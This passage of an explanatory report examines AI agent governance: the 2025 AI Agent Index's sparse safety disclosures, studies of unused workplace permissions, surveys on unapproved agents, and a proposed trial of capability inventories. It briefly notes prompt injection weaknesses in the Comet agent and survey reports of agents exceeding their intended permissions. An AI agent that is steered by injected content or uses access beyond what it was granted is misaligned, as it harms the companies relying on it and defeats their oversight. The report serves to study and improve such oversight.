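*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is an inventory that outsiders compiled from public information. It covers 30 widely used agents, with 45 entries for each. Eight of the entries for each agent concern safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of these 240 safety entries. They documented isolation from the rest of the system for only nine agents. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and they gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

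The researchers did not test the agents' behaviour, so the index describes what companies disclose. Its case study of Comet lists several prompt injection weaknesses and notes that Perplexity had published no safety evaluation specific to the product. The case study does not mention the local-command interface, although the index runs to the end of December 2025, six weeks after SquareX's report.

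Staufer and colleagues also describe why nobody may be able to complete an inventory alone. When a business builds an agent on a platform such as HubSpot, the platform company cannot foresee how the business will use the agent, and the business cannot inspect the model, so each would have to supply the entries the other is missing.

Inside companies, the largest recent figures on unused permissions come from a joint study by Oso, which sells software for controlling agents' permissions, and Cyera, which sells data security. The study covered 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) says that workers use less than 4% of the access they have. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) explains the finding differently, saying that only 4 in 100 workers do anything in most of the applications and that those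 who do use 17% of their permissions.

These statements do not agree. If active and inactive workers hold similar numbers of permissions, the share in use would be

0.04 × 0.17 ≈ 0.007,

or about 0.7%. The 4% may therefore be a share of workers that Oso has presented as a share of permissions. Either way, most of the access lies unused, largely because people never open the application.

Oso counts a permission to read documents as fully used once a worker has opened one document, even if the permission covers a thousand. By that measure, an office assistant that had read one harmless file would have no unused permission to read files, although it could still open the salary table. Oso also studied workers, not AI agents. Its findings are relevant to agents that inherit an employee's account, as the GitHub connector did, but they do not show what those agents use or need.

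Many companies do not know which agents they have. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unapproved agents. Respondents could count only the ones they had found, so the real numbers may be higher. Only 15% said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and 8% said their agents never exceeded their intended permissions. Only 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, so the answers about exceeded permissions are partly guesswork.

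O'Reilly collects similar surveys from companies that sell security or identity products:

| Company behind the survey | Finding |
|---|---|
| Verizon | 45% of employees use AI tools their employer has not approved |
| Saviynt | 75% of security chiefs have found unapproved AI tools in production |
| Netwrix | 76% of organisations do not fully govern or monitor identities that belong to software |
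| CyberArk | 91% of security staff say at least half of their privileged access is permanently on |
| Delinea | 74% of organisations say software and AI agents need permanent access to keep services running |

Most of these figures cover more than AI integrations. An employee who asks a public chatbot to improve a letter counts as using an unapproved AI tool, and most software identities belong to ordinary programs. The surveys' sponsors also benefit if customers worry about unknown agents. But the surveys all indicate that many companies could not fill in even the first column of an inventory.

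### Whether inventories bring earlier discovery

No published study appears to have tested whether companies with capability inventories discover dangerous capabilities sooner. The closest evidence comes from Teleport (2026), which sells access controls and surveyed 205 security and infrastructure leaders. Companies whose AI systems had excessive permissions reported 4.5 times as many security incidents as those that enforced least privilege.

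Teleport compared how many incidents companies had, not how long capabilities stayed hidden, and it did not compare companies with and without inventories. It is also unclear whether excessive access caused the incidents. A company that has just had an incident is more likely to conclude that its AI had too much access, and a cautious company may both restrict its agents and use fewer of them.

Researchers could test capability inventories directly without much difficulty. They could place harmless stand-ins for excess capabilities in the systems of volunteer companies, such as a token that opens only an empty database or an outward channel that leads to the researchers' own server. Half the companies, chosen at random, would keep an inventory and analyse its routes every month, while the others carried on as before. The researchers would record how many stand-ins each group found and how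 many days it took.
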